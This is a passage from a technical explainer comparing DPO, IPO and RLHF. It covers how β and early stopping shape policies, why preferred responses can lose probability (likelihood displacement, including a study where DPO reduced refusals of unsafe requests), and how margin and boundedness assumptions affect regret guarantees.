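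In practice, β still affects DPO policies because training stops long before the loss reaches its limit. Suppose h starts at zero and follows simple gradient descent on one label. After 10,000 units of training time, h is about 46 at a β of 0.1, 9.2 at a β of 1 and 1.4 at a β of 10. In the two-response example, the probability of A is then 80 per cent at a β of 10, and reaching 99 per cent would take roughly 10¹⁸ units. A large β therefore still restrains the policy, but how much depends on the length of the run.

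The proof that DPO and RLHF share a best policy assumes unrestricted optimisation, and Hu and colleagues point out that early stopping is a restriction. In a small simulation, they added the same penalty on the policy's size to both methods, and the two resulting policies moved further apart as the penalty grew. Early stopping may still restrain DPO, but a developer who relies on it can no longer assume that DPO will produce the same policy as RLHF.

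### Why a separate reward model helps

RLHF trains its reward model on the same labels as DPO and with the same loss, which also pushes that model toward infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues argue that the reward model underfits, so the reward gaps it learns stay finite, and the policy then trains against those gaps.

Suppose the reward gap is 1.3, which matches the average confidence of Zhang and colleagues' majority-trained model on agreed MultiPref pairs. In the two-response example, a fully optimised policy then gives A a probability of 53 per cent when β is 10 and 79 per cent when β is 1. The gap may be wrong, but it is fixed before policy training begins, so β controls the distance from the reference policy as intended.

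In DPO, by contrast, one stopping point determines both how strongly the model has fitted the labels and how far the policy has moved. A developer can stop a DPO run early, as Azar and colleagues acknowledge, so RLHF differs from DPO in degree, by having a second control.

### Deriving a loss with a finite target

IPO replaces the logit with the identity function, Ψ(p) = p. The objective becomes

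maximise (average probability that π's response beats one from μ) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as RLHF with the reward replaced by a response's average probability of beating responses from the reference policy. This average is the response's win rate, w(y), and it counts a response as having an even chance against itself. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can't change the relative probability of two responses by more than a factor of e^(1/β). This limit is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

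The best policy has the same form as before, which means that for every pair

h = (w(A) − w(B))/β.

A developer could train a policy by minimising the squared distance between the two sides, but nobody knows the win rates, and estimating them would require another model. Azar and colleagues found that a single label can take the place of the difference in win rates. Let I be 1 if A won and 0 if B won, and use the loss

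(h − I/β)².

For one pair in isolation, this looks wrong. If A and B are equally good, the label averages one half, while the correct target for h is zero. The errors cancel across the dataset, however, because h is one term for A minus one term for B. Write s(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). If both responses come independently from μ, then

average of (s(A) − s(B)) × I = average of s(y) × (2w(y) − 1),

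and (s(A) − s(B)) × (w(A) − w(B)) has the same average, because win rates average one half. These are the only parts of the two squared losses that involve both the policy and people's preferences. The losses therefore differ by a constant and have the same best policy.

Each record can also count twice, once with the chosen response in first position and once with it in second position. This reduces the variance of the estimate and gives

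½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + a constant.

The squared term on the right is the IPO loss. It is lowest when h equals 1/(2β) and rises as h increases beyond that value.

In the example about the tides, β was 0.1 and the half-trained policy had log-ratios of +4 and −4, so h was 8. IPO's target for h at that β is 5, so an IPO update would reduce h, whereas a DPO update would increase it further.

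When several people label the same pair and a fraction p of them choose A, IPO's best-fitting h is (2p − 1)/(2β). At a β of 0.1, the two methods compare as follows:

| Observed frequency of A | Best-fitting h, DPO | Best-fitting h, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 0.999 | 69 | 4.99 |
| 1 | infinite | 5.0 |

Mistaking a preference of 0.9 for a certainty is therefore a modest error under IPO, since it raises the target by a quarter. The table also shows that β isn't comparable between the two methods, so setting it to 0.1 in both doesn't make the penalties equally strong.

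The derivation requires both responses to come independently from the same distribution, μ, which isn't the case when a developer pairs the best-scoring response with the worst, as the Apertus team did. μ must also cover every response the reference policy can produce. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses in which μ covers only two. The loss then fixes the ratio between those two but leaves the probability of the third unconstrained, so infinitely many policies minimise it. On real data, IPO's squared loss still has a finite target for each pair, but minimising it may not maximise the objective that motivated it.

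### The small experiments

The 2024 paper tested IPO only on problems with two to four possible responses and no prompt. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and p = 1, the win rates are 3/4 and 1/4. IPO's best policy then gives the winner a probability of σ(0.5/β), which is 51 per cent at β = 10, 62 per cent at β = 1 and 99.3 per cent at β = 0.1. DPO's best policy gives the winner 100 per cent at every β.

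The researchers next trained a policy on three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. The policy consisted of three adjustable numbers. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. DPO converged on always producing A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference policy when β was large. You can calculate by hand that, at a β of 1, the IPO loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of 45, 32 and 23 per cent.

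These runs confirm the mathematics, but 18,000 steps on three comparisons bring a policy far closer to convergence than one pass over a preference dataset brings a language model. The runs therefore show the policy that DPO tends toward, but give little idea of how close ordinary training gets to it.

Azar and colleagues also report that DPO gives a probability of zero to a response that never wins, and they expect such responses to be more common in real data than responses that beat all others. When there are many possible responses and few comparisons, some responses will appear only once and lose. The dataset printed for this experiment can't produce the result, because A and B each beat the other once and C never appears. If the dataset also included one comparison in which B beat C, DPO would give C a probability of zero, while IPO at a β of 1 would give it 23 per cent.

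The last experiment used four responses with the following preference probabilities. Each row shows how likely people are to prefer that response to each of the others.

| | A | B | C | D | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The paper reports that at a β of 0.1, IPO chose D, which beats every other response, whereas DPO chose A because A beats B with probability 0.99. The IPO result follows from the table, but the DPO result does not, so the example does not illustrate how one nearly deterministic preference can distort a policy. The average logit is 0.60 for A and 0.82 for D, so even the logit objective favours D. A would overtake D only if it beat B with probability above about 0.996.

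DPO doesn't quite optimise the logit objective here, either. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model and step 1 of the argument fails. If all pairs are equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their win rates, which again puts D first. It would also give A only about a 0.63 probability of beating B, far below 0.99. The reported choice of A may reflect which comparisons happened to be in the training sample.

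The argument about the KL penalty doesn't apply when the comparisons satisfy Ford's condition. In the example, the other entries would satisfy it even if A beat B every time, so DPO's best-fitting gap would be finite and β would still matter. The argument still covers the most common kind of preference data, prompts with two responses and one label, because these fail the condition.

### The case against IPO

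IPO keeps its target finite by ignoring how strongly people prefer one response to the other. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that the target is the same for every pair. It is always an implicit reward gap of 1/2, which corresponds to 62 per cent agreement under the Bradley-Terry model. IPO therefore pushes too hard on pairs that divide people more evenly than that, and too weakly on pairs where one response is clearly better. Fisch and colleagues similarly describe IPO as training a policy to match a reward that gives all chosen responses one score and all rejected responses another.

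The objection is correct for pairs with one label, but DPO can't distinguish strong preferences from weak ones in those pairs either, and its target for all of them is infinite. IPO limits the damage from not knowing how strong a preference is. It recovers some information about strength when a pair has several labels, or when pairs share features. If the longer response wins 60 of 100 comparisons and length is the only feature, the best-fitting h is 0.1/β, a fifth of IPO's target for a pair with one label.

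Fisch and colleagues also show that IPO can respond to supporting evidence in the wrong direction. Suppose A beats B and B beats C. With a β of 1 and a uniform reference policy, IPO gives A a probability of 51 per cent and C 19 per cent. Adding a comparison in which A beats C should raise A's probability, but A falls to 45 per cent and C rises to 23. This happens because the first two comparisons put A and C 1.0 apart in log-probability, while the new one has a target of 0.5 and so reduces the gap. The effect grows with the number of responses. In a chain of ten, adding all the implied comparisons reduces the gap in log-probability between best and worst by 80 per cent.

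A reasonable defence of IPO is that only the dataset with every comparison meets its sampling assumption. IPO's answer on that dataset is correct for an objective based on win rates, and its answer on the incomplete chain is the distorted one. But a developer can't count on having every comparison, and a method is hard to interpret when its results depend this much on which pairs the dataset includes.

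A response's win rate also depends on which responses it is compared with. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any fixed distribution of comparison responses, there are preferences under which a majority prefers one response to each alternative but IPO does not rank it first. Suppose 51 per cent of people prefer A to B, 51 per cent prefer A to C and 99 per cent prefer B to C. If all three responses are sampled equally often, their win rates are 0.51, 0.66 and 0.33, and IPO favours B. With A and B equally common, A would come first only if C made up less than about 2 per cent of the sampled responses.

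DPO would also favour B here, so this example gives no reason to prefer DPO to IPO. DPO has an advantage when the Bradley-Terry model holds, because its best policy then doesn't depend on which responses developers sample. IPO's probabilities still depend on the sampling, but Chen, He and colleagues prove that its ranking doesn't under a weaker condition that every Bradley-Terry population meets. This condition requires that if A ranks above B and B above C, people prefer A to C at least as strongly as they prefer A to B or B to C.

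Neither method preserves a population's mix of opinions. Hu and colleagues simulated three responses whose ideal probabilities were 60, 30 and 10 per cent. With β close to zero, DPO and IPO both converged on producing only the first response. They also prove that if a policy is already right on some prompts, neither method can improve it on others without making it worse on those. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer A and the reference policy already produces A 70 per cent of the time. At a β of 1, IPO raises A's share to 74 per cent and DPO raises it to 84 per cent.

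IPO limits only how far a policy moves from its reference policy. Some developers train in rounds, using each new policy as the reference for the next. If everyone prefers A to B, each round of IPO adds 0.5/β to the log-odds of A. At a β of 1, ten rounds take A from 50 to 99.3 per cent. Chen, He and colleagues prove that, under a slightly stricter version of their ranking condition, a policy trained this way ends up producing only the top response. In their simulations on 4,924 sets of four responses, relying more on the latest policy as the reference or weakening the penalty made the final policy more concentrated. On another 118 sets with cyclic preferences, both changes tended to make the policy oscillate. They find similar behaviour with DPO.

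### DPO and IPO on benchmarks

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning compare the methods on full language models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ten preference methods, including one of their own. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight methods on several models, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. All figures below are percentage win rates. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test how well models respond to user requests, and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval 2 corrects for a bias towards long responses.

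| Test | Study | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Yang and colleagues | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Yang and colleagues | 25.1 | 20.4 |
| Arena-Hard | Yang and colleagues | 28.9 | 26.9 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Gorbatovski and colleagues | 19.0 | 19.1 |
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | Gorbatovski and colleagues | 91.2 | 91.4 |

DPO's lead in Yang and colleagues' results is clearest on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, the 90 per cent confidence intervals overlap. In the tuned comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the methods are practically tied, and the difference on summaries is one summary out of 500, though on Mistral 7B, IPO had the best length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of their eight methods.

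The tuned comparison deserves more weight on the narrow question of which loss is better. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that the best DPO learning rate changes with model size and that good settings for one dataset don't carry over to another, so a gap of three to five points can come from the settings rather than the loss. Lambert suggests comparing DPO and IPO as an exercise and expects the choice of data to matter more than small differences between these losses.

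In a third comparison, Fisch and colleagues chose 30,000 pairs of Reddit summaries so that the longer one won anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent of the time. They trained policies with DPO and IPO, trying seven penalty strengths for each, and trained others to match the reward gaps of a separate reward model. When longer summaries won half the time or less, which ran against the preferences used for the final scoring, every method that matched a reward model beat both DPO and IPO. This fits the view that a separate reward model provides useful restraint, although the experiment tested a bias in the data rather than unanimous labels.

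None of these studies varied the number of labels per pair or the strength of agreement, so they can't show whether IPO does better on pairs whose labels look certain, where its theory predicts an advantage.

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) chose IPO for that reason in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, where they trained a translation model on machine translations that professionals had corrected. They treated each correction as preferable to the original by construction, so the label was deterministic. However, each label came from only one editor, and another might have corrected the sentence differently or left it alone.

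Adding IPO after training on the corrected translations raised an automatic quality score from 97.0 to 97.5 for English to German and from 93.6 to 94.4 for English to Russian. IPO without the first stage reached only 72.9 for Russian, perhaps partly because editors had left 57 per cent of the Russian training translations unchanged. In those pairs the chosen and rejected texts are identical, so h is zero for any policy and the pair contributes nothing to IPO training. Berger and colleagues did not train a model with DPO, so the gain can't be attributed to IPO's finite target.

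## Why the preferred response can lose probability too

The DPO loss depends on how much training has changed the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected response's. The loss can therefore fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

In the tides example, the log-probability of answer A rose by 4 and the log-probability of answer B fell by 4. If A's log-probability had instead fallen by 5 and B's by 13, the reward gap and the loss would be the same, but the model would be about 150 times less likely to produce A than before training.

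Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it in training and on held-out test pairs. The probability lost by the preferred and rejected responses must go to other responses, which may never have been compared with either one.

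### Optimal policies that avoid the preferred responses

Fisch and colleagues prove that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while almost never producing a preferred response. They assume a dataset of pairs without prompts, in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a policy with one free parameter per response. Under these assumptions, every policy that minimises the loss has an infinite reward gap for each pair, whatever the value of β (their Proposition 1).

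Corollary 1 also assumes that the reference policy gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A policy then minimises the loss if and only if the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero and every preferred response keeps a probability above zero. The preferred responses' probabilities can be arbitrarily small, so nearly all the probability can go to responses outside the dataset.

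Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and one annotator preferred A to B. Nobody has labelled C. At a β of 0.1, the loss for some possible policies is:

| Policy | A | B | C | A's probability divided by B's | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.693 |
| Mostly A | 0.8 | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 0.335 |
| Mostly C | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.335 |
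| Almost only C | 0.001 | 10⁻¹² | 0.999 | 1 billion | 0.119 |

The last policy has the lowest loss, although it produces A only once in a thousand attempts.

Even if the best-fitting gap were finite, C could still take any share of the probability, as in Azar and colleagues' three-response example for IPO. With a single label, B's probability also has to go to zero.

Corollary 1 describes which policies are optimal but doesn't show which of them training finds. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent on this label would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged, so A's probability would rise at every step. In a language model, A's probability can fall because the same parameters affect many responses.

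### A model that ignores word order

Fisch and colleagues illustrate the effect of shared parameters with a bag-of-words model, which gives each word one score and draws every word of a response independently. Training on a single pair changes each word's score in proportion to its count in the preferred response minus its count in the rejected one.

Suppose the preferred response is "the sea rises twice a day" and the rejected one is "the sea rises once a day". Training raises the score of "twice", lowers that of "once" and leaves the rest unchanged. With a vocabulary of ten equally likely words and a β of 0.1, this gives:

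| Reward gap | Share of generated words that are "twice" | Probability of the preferred response, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | the same |
| 0.16 | 21% | 1.5 times higher |
| 0.8 | 87% | 1,100 times lower |
| 2.2 | 99.99% | about 10¹⁸ times lower |

The preferred response contains "twice" only once, so its probability starts to fall when the model uses that word for more than about a fifth of its output. Eventually, the model writes "twice" six times in a row. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in general, probability moves from the preferred response to responses made up only of the words with the largest difference in counts. They also prove that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability falls during training. The bound starts at 1, so the probability can still rise for a while, as it does here.

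The preferred response is most likely to lose probability when the two responses are similar. If two six-word responses had no words in common and repeated none, all six words of the preferred response would gain probability equally, and the probability of the whole response would rise towards 1 in 46,656. Each word's score would also have to change only a sixth as much to produce the same reward gap, because twelve words would contribute to it instead of two. A developer who stops training early enough to limit the loss in similar pairs may therefore underfit the more distinct ones.

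The bag-of-words model exaggerates the problem. A real language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so it can learn to write "twice" after "the sea rises" without writing it everywhere. The opening words that both responses share have the same probability in each, so they cancel out of the DPO loss. But a real model's predictions also share parameters, and training can move probability to worse outputs than a repeated word.

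### Training on a single word

Razin and colleagues tested three language models on prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees. They first trained each model for one epoch to give the preferred answers, then applied DPO to a single prompt with one-token responses. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Variants are the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space.

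| Model | Label | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a space, "Yes" and its variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "No", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
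| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The size of the drop in the preferred response's probability is a poor guide to the harm. Training Llama to prefer "Yes" over "No" removed almost all the probability of "Yes", but other spellings of the same answer gained it. When the preferred and rejected tokens had similar meanings, words with the opposite meaning often gained probability.

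The preferred response can lose probability because of how a model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a vector, and it scores each token by taking the dot product of that vector with the token's own vector. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the text's vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common, such as negation.

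Suppose each token's list has two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for some unrelated quality. "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−2, −1) and "Yes" is (2, 2). The difference between the preferred "No" and the rejected "Never" is (0, 2), so training increases only the second number in the representation of the text. This raises the score of "Yes" twice as fast as the score of "No". Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 85 per cent for "No", 10 for "Never" and 5 for "Yes". When the reward gap reaches 0.8 (at a β of 0.1), "No" has fallen to 24 per cent and "Yes" has risen to 76. These numbers are invented, but Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability changes in this way. It rises less, or falls more, the more the token's list resembles the rejected token's and the more the lists of other likely tokens align with the difference between the two.

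### Longer responses

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a condition that applies to responses of any length. Write g⁺ for the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest, and g⁻ for the rejected response's. After one small DPO step,

change in log π(preferred) ≈ C × (|g⁺|² − g⁺ · g⁻)

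change in log π(rejected) ≈ C × (g⁺ · g⁻ − |g⁻|²).

The positive number C is the learning rate times β times the modelled probability that the rejected response is preferred. The difference between the two changes is C × |g⁺ − g⁻|², so the reward gap never shrinks. But the preferred response loses probability whenever g⁺ · g⁻ is larger than |g⁺|². For example, if the rejected response's gradient is twice as long as the preferred one's, this happens when the cosine of the angle between them exceeds 0.5. Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected response often has the longer gradient. Both responses can also gain probability, which is a problem if the developer wants to suppress the rejected one.

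Lowering an unlikely token's probability can also raise the probability of the most likely token. Suppose three next tokens have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. A gradient step of size 1 against the third raises the first token's score by 0.7 and the second's by only 0.2. The new probabilities are 83, 14 and 2 per cent, so the second token loses probability even though it wasn't labelled. The step in favour of the preferred token cancels this side effect when the preferred and rejected tokens follow the same text, but not after the responses diverge. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes this as a squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports it in Pythia-410M, a small model trained on Anthropic's preference data. Both labelled responses could lose probability while outputs that were already very likely gained it.

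Razin and colleagues developed the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score to predict which pairs cause displacement. They sum the model's internal representations over the tokens of each response, giving H⁺ for the preferred response and H⁻ for the rejected one. The score is H⁺ · H⁻ − |H⁺|², and a higher score means the responses are more similar.

They then trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score's range. In two public preference datasets, training on sets with higher scores caused larger falls in the preferred responses' log-probability, while training on sets with low scores raised it. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the falls, although Pal and colleagues had earlier proposed it as the explanation. Two responses can therefore differ in wording and still be similar by the score's measure.

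### When both responses are refusals

Razin and colleagues also tried to make two models better at refusing unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a safety test, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over other responses, and used a reward model to choose the preferred response when both were of the same type.

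After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on test prompts. In over 70 per cent of the training pairs, both responses were refusals, and training on these pairs alone also lowered the refusal rate.

The labels here looked far more certain than the preferences behind them. Many people would presumably accept either refusal in a pair, and the results were similar when the researchers broke ties at random. Yet each pair entered the DPO loss as a clear win. If many annotators had labelled each pair and split evenly, the best-fitting gap would have been zero, and the pair would not have pushed the model to change.

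Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rate. Most of these pairs contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. Keeping up to 15 per cent also worked, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again.

### Correct and incorrect solutions

A correct solution to a mathematical problem often shares most of its steps with an incorrect one. Oh and colleagues measured the updates that DPO-style training would make on three datasets. Updates for the preferred and rejected responses opposed each other much more strongly on mathematical solutions than on film reviews or chatbot conversations, and the incorrect solutions consistently had the larger gradients. Yuan and colleagues predict that both responses lose probability under these conditions.

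Displacement could be especially harmful here. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that only a few responses to such a problem are correct, so probability lost by a correct response is likely to go to a wrong one. But a correct solution can be worded in many ways, and the probability might go to another correct wording instead.

One remedy is DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, the method adds a penalty to the DPO loss only when the preferred response is less likely than it is under the reference policy. Oh and colleagues compared the two methods on seven mathematical benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

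| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO-Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.8 | 47.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.6 | 45.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.0 |

DPO improved both Qwen models despite the heavy overlap between correct and incorrect solutions. DPO-Positive did better on only one of the three models, though it should have done better on all three if the preferred response's falling probability were the main obstacle.

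Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) test this more directly in *3D-Properties* by measuring both accuracy and the probability of the preferred solutions. They trained two Baichuan2 models with DPO on 5,826 pairs. The preferred solutions came from either a Baichuan2 model or the dataset's answer key, and the rejected ones came from either Baichuan2 or a weaker Qwen model. GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, which earned full marks on 32.2 per cent of problems before training.

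| Preferred solution | Rejected solution | Change in preferred log-probability, per token | Change in rejected log-probability, per token | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 37.1% |
| Answer key | Baichuan2 | +0.05 | −0.31 | 32.9% |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.07 | −0.17 | 28.3% |
| Answer key | Qwen | +0.09 | −0.12 | 26.8% |

The preferred solutions lost probability only in the version that scored best, and the same was true of the larger, 33-billion-parameter model. Even a change of −0.05 per token in log-probability makes a 200-token solution about 22,000 times less likely.

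Yan, Miao and colleagues attribute the first version's success to the slow decline in the probability of its rejected solutions. That doesn't explain the ranking of the other three versions, since the one with the fastest decline did best. The four versions also used different solutions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of displacement. It does show that a model can improve while its preferred responses become less likely.

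### Too few parameters

A model may also be unable to represent the policy implied by people's preferences. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. θ starts at zero, so all three are equally likely at first.

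Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between B and C. The Bradley-Terry model implies that 73 per cent of annotators prefer B, and DPO matches this by setting θ to 1/β. With β = 1, B's probability rises from 33 to 67 per cent, but the probability of A, the best response, falls to 9 per cent because raising θ makes A less likely. The average reward drops from 1.0 to 0.85. RLHF with the true rewards would have lowered θ and made A more likely.

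No label in this example is close to certain, and the result holds even with unlimited data. It does depend on which pairs the developer collected. With enough comparisons between A and B, DPO would have moved θ the other way.

A model with billions of parameters is far less constrained than this and can often fit every pair in its training data. Gopalan and colleagues argue that it still can't adjust the probability of every possible response independently. However, Razin and colleagues produced displacement by training on a single prompt, so limited capacity isn't necessary for it.

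### What certain labels contribute

In the equations from Yuan and colleagues, the label affects C, the size of each step, while the gradients determine whether the preferred response, A, gains or loses probability. When every label favours A, C shrinks as the reward gap grows but never reaches zero, so any decline in A's probability continues for as long as training does. If 90 per cent of a pair's labels favour A, C reaches zero at a reward gap of 2.2 and the decline stops.

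In both invented examples, with "twice" and with "Yes", the preferred response had already lost most of its probability by the time the gap reached 0.8. If 90 per cent of people really preferred that response, accurate labels wouldn't have prevented this, because training would still have widened the gap past 0.8.

Preferred responses have also lost probability in experiments without an infinite target. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement with IPO, whose best-fitting gap is finite. Oh and colleagues studied a method that rewards correct solutions and penalises incorrect ones without using the Bradley-Terry model, and the probabilities of both kinds of solution fell together.

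Longer training makes the damage worse. In that experiment, accuracy dropped sharply after about 14,000 steps, and Oh and colleagues note that Pal and colleagues had seen a similar collapse with DPO. Yan, Miao and colleagues also trained a small network for 500 epochs on four prompts and ten possible responses. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it to two responses that never appeared in the training data.

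The paper attributes this fall to an imbalance in the slopes of the loss. As a rejected response's probability approaches zero, the slope with respect to that probability grows without limit, while the slope with respect to the preferred response's probability vanishes. But this imbalance appears only when the slopes are measured against probabilities. Against log-probabilities, they are always equal in size and opposite in sign, and according to the paper's appendix, gradients for single tokens are on the same scale. Shared parameters better explain why the preferred response loses probability, and it keeps losing probability because deterministic labels never stop pushing.

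### When a fall is harmless

Some researchers regard the fall as expected. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* reports an argument based on KL divergence. For responses drawn from the reference policy,

average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = −KL(π_ref, π),

which is never positive. Any training that changes the policy therefore makes the reference policy's own responses less likely on average. Developers often train the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses before they start DPO, so those responses are typical of it and should lose probability too.

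The argument doesn't mean that preferred responses must lose probability, because they are a selected group and can differ from the average. If two responses start at 50 per cent each and the preferred one rises to 90 per cent, the average log-ratio across the two is −0.51 even though the preferred response gained probability. Preferred solutions also gained probability in three of the four Baichuan2 versions.

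A fall in the preferred response's probability can even be desirable, because a model that has learned from the comparison may produce something better than either response. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They suggest that it may often be benign in ordinary instruction-following, since DPO has improved many models there.

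To tell the two apart, a developer has to look at what the model now produces. They can sample responses to the same prompts before and after training and have people compare the new ones with the recorded preferred response. Refusals and mathematical answers are easier to check, because a classifier can count refusals and an answer key can be used to count correct answers. For mathematics, the developer could also track correct solutions that were not in the training data. If those became more likely while the recorded solutions became less likely, the model would only have changed its wording.

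Razin and colleagues found stronger evidence of harm by removing the suspected cause. When they filtered out the pairs with high CHES scores, the models refused more unsafe requests, which ties the earlier drop in refusals to those pairs. In the mathematical benchmarks, directly penalising the fall in the preferred response's probability helped one model and hurt the other two.

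## What margin and boundedness assumptions leave out

Infinite reward gaps rarely come up in theoretical guarantees for preference training because the assumptions exclude them. Under a margin condition, few preference probabilities lie close to one half, so most reward gaps are well away from zero and the better response is easy to identify. A boundedness condition caps every reward gap at a fixed value, so a reasonable number of labels is enough to measure any gap.

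Preferences that nearly everyone shares satisfy the margin condition but come close to violating the boundedness condition. When p is 0.99, a few labels show which response people prefer, but measuring the reward gap of 4.6 precisely takes thousands. A guarantee that relies on both conditions therefore needs preference probabilities that are far enough from 1/2 but not too close to 0 or 1. Both conditions describe people's preference probabilities, not labels, so a population can satisfy them even when every label in the dataset looks certain.

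### A guarantee that improves with clear preferences

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) use both conditions in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. They study a policy that always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. Its regret is the average true reward it loses compared with always choosing the best response. If its response is 0.5 worse than the best one on one prompt in ten, and it picks the best response on the rest, its regret is 0.05.

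Their margin condition limits how often the best response only narrowly beats an alternative. Let p be the probability that people prefer the best response to that alternative. For every t between 0 and 1/2,

share of prompts with p ≤ 1/2 + t is at most c × t^(α/(1−α)).

Here c is a constant, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how clear preferences are. When α is 0, the condition excludes nothing. A larger α makes the right-hand side fall faster as t shrinks, so fewer prompts can have nearly tied responses.

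Under this condition, Luo and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ constant × (squared error)^(1/(3−2α)).

The squared error is the squared difference between estimated and true rewards, summed over the responses to a prompt and averaged over prompts. Without the margin condition, their exponent is 1/3. The table shows the bound for a squared error of 0.01, omitting the constant. The last column gives the lowest median p that the condition allows when c has its smallest possible value, which is 2^(α/(1−α)) because p can't exceed 1.

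| α | Exponent | Bound on regret | Lowest possible median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin condition | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Approaching 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

The proof divides the prompts by how far the best response leads in reward. Where it leads by less than a threshold η, a mistake lowers the reward by at most η. Where it leads by more, the policy makes a mistake only if the errors in its estimated rewards add up to more than η, and the share of prompts where this happens is at most proportional to the squared error divided by η². A margin condition makes narrow leads rare, so the proof can use a larger η, which reduces the bound on mistakes on the other prompts.

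The comparison with an exponent of 1/3 makes the margin condition look more valuable than it is. The policy picks a response whose estimated reward is at least as high as that of the best response, so the reward it loses can't exceed the sum of the estimation errors on those two responses. Regret is therefore at most √2 times the square root of the squared error, even without a margin condition. This bound has an exponent of 1/2, and for a squared error of 0.01 it equals 0.14. The theorem has a better exponent only if α is above 0.5.

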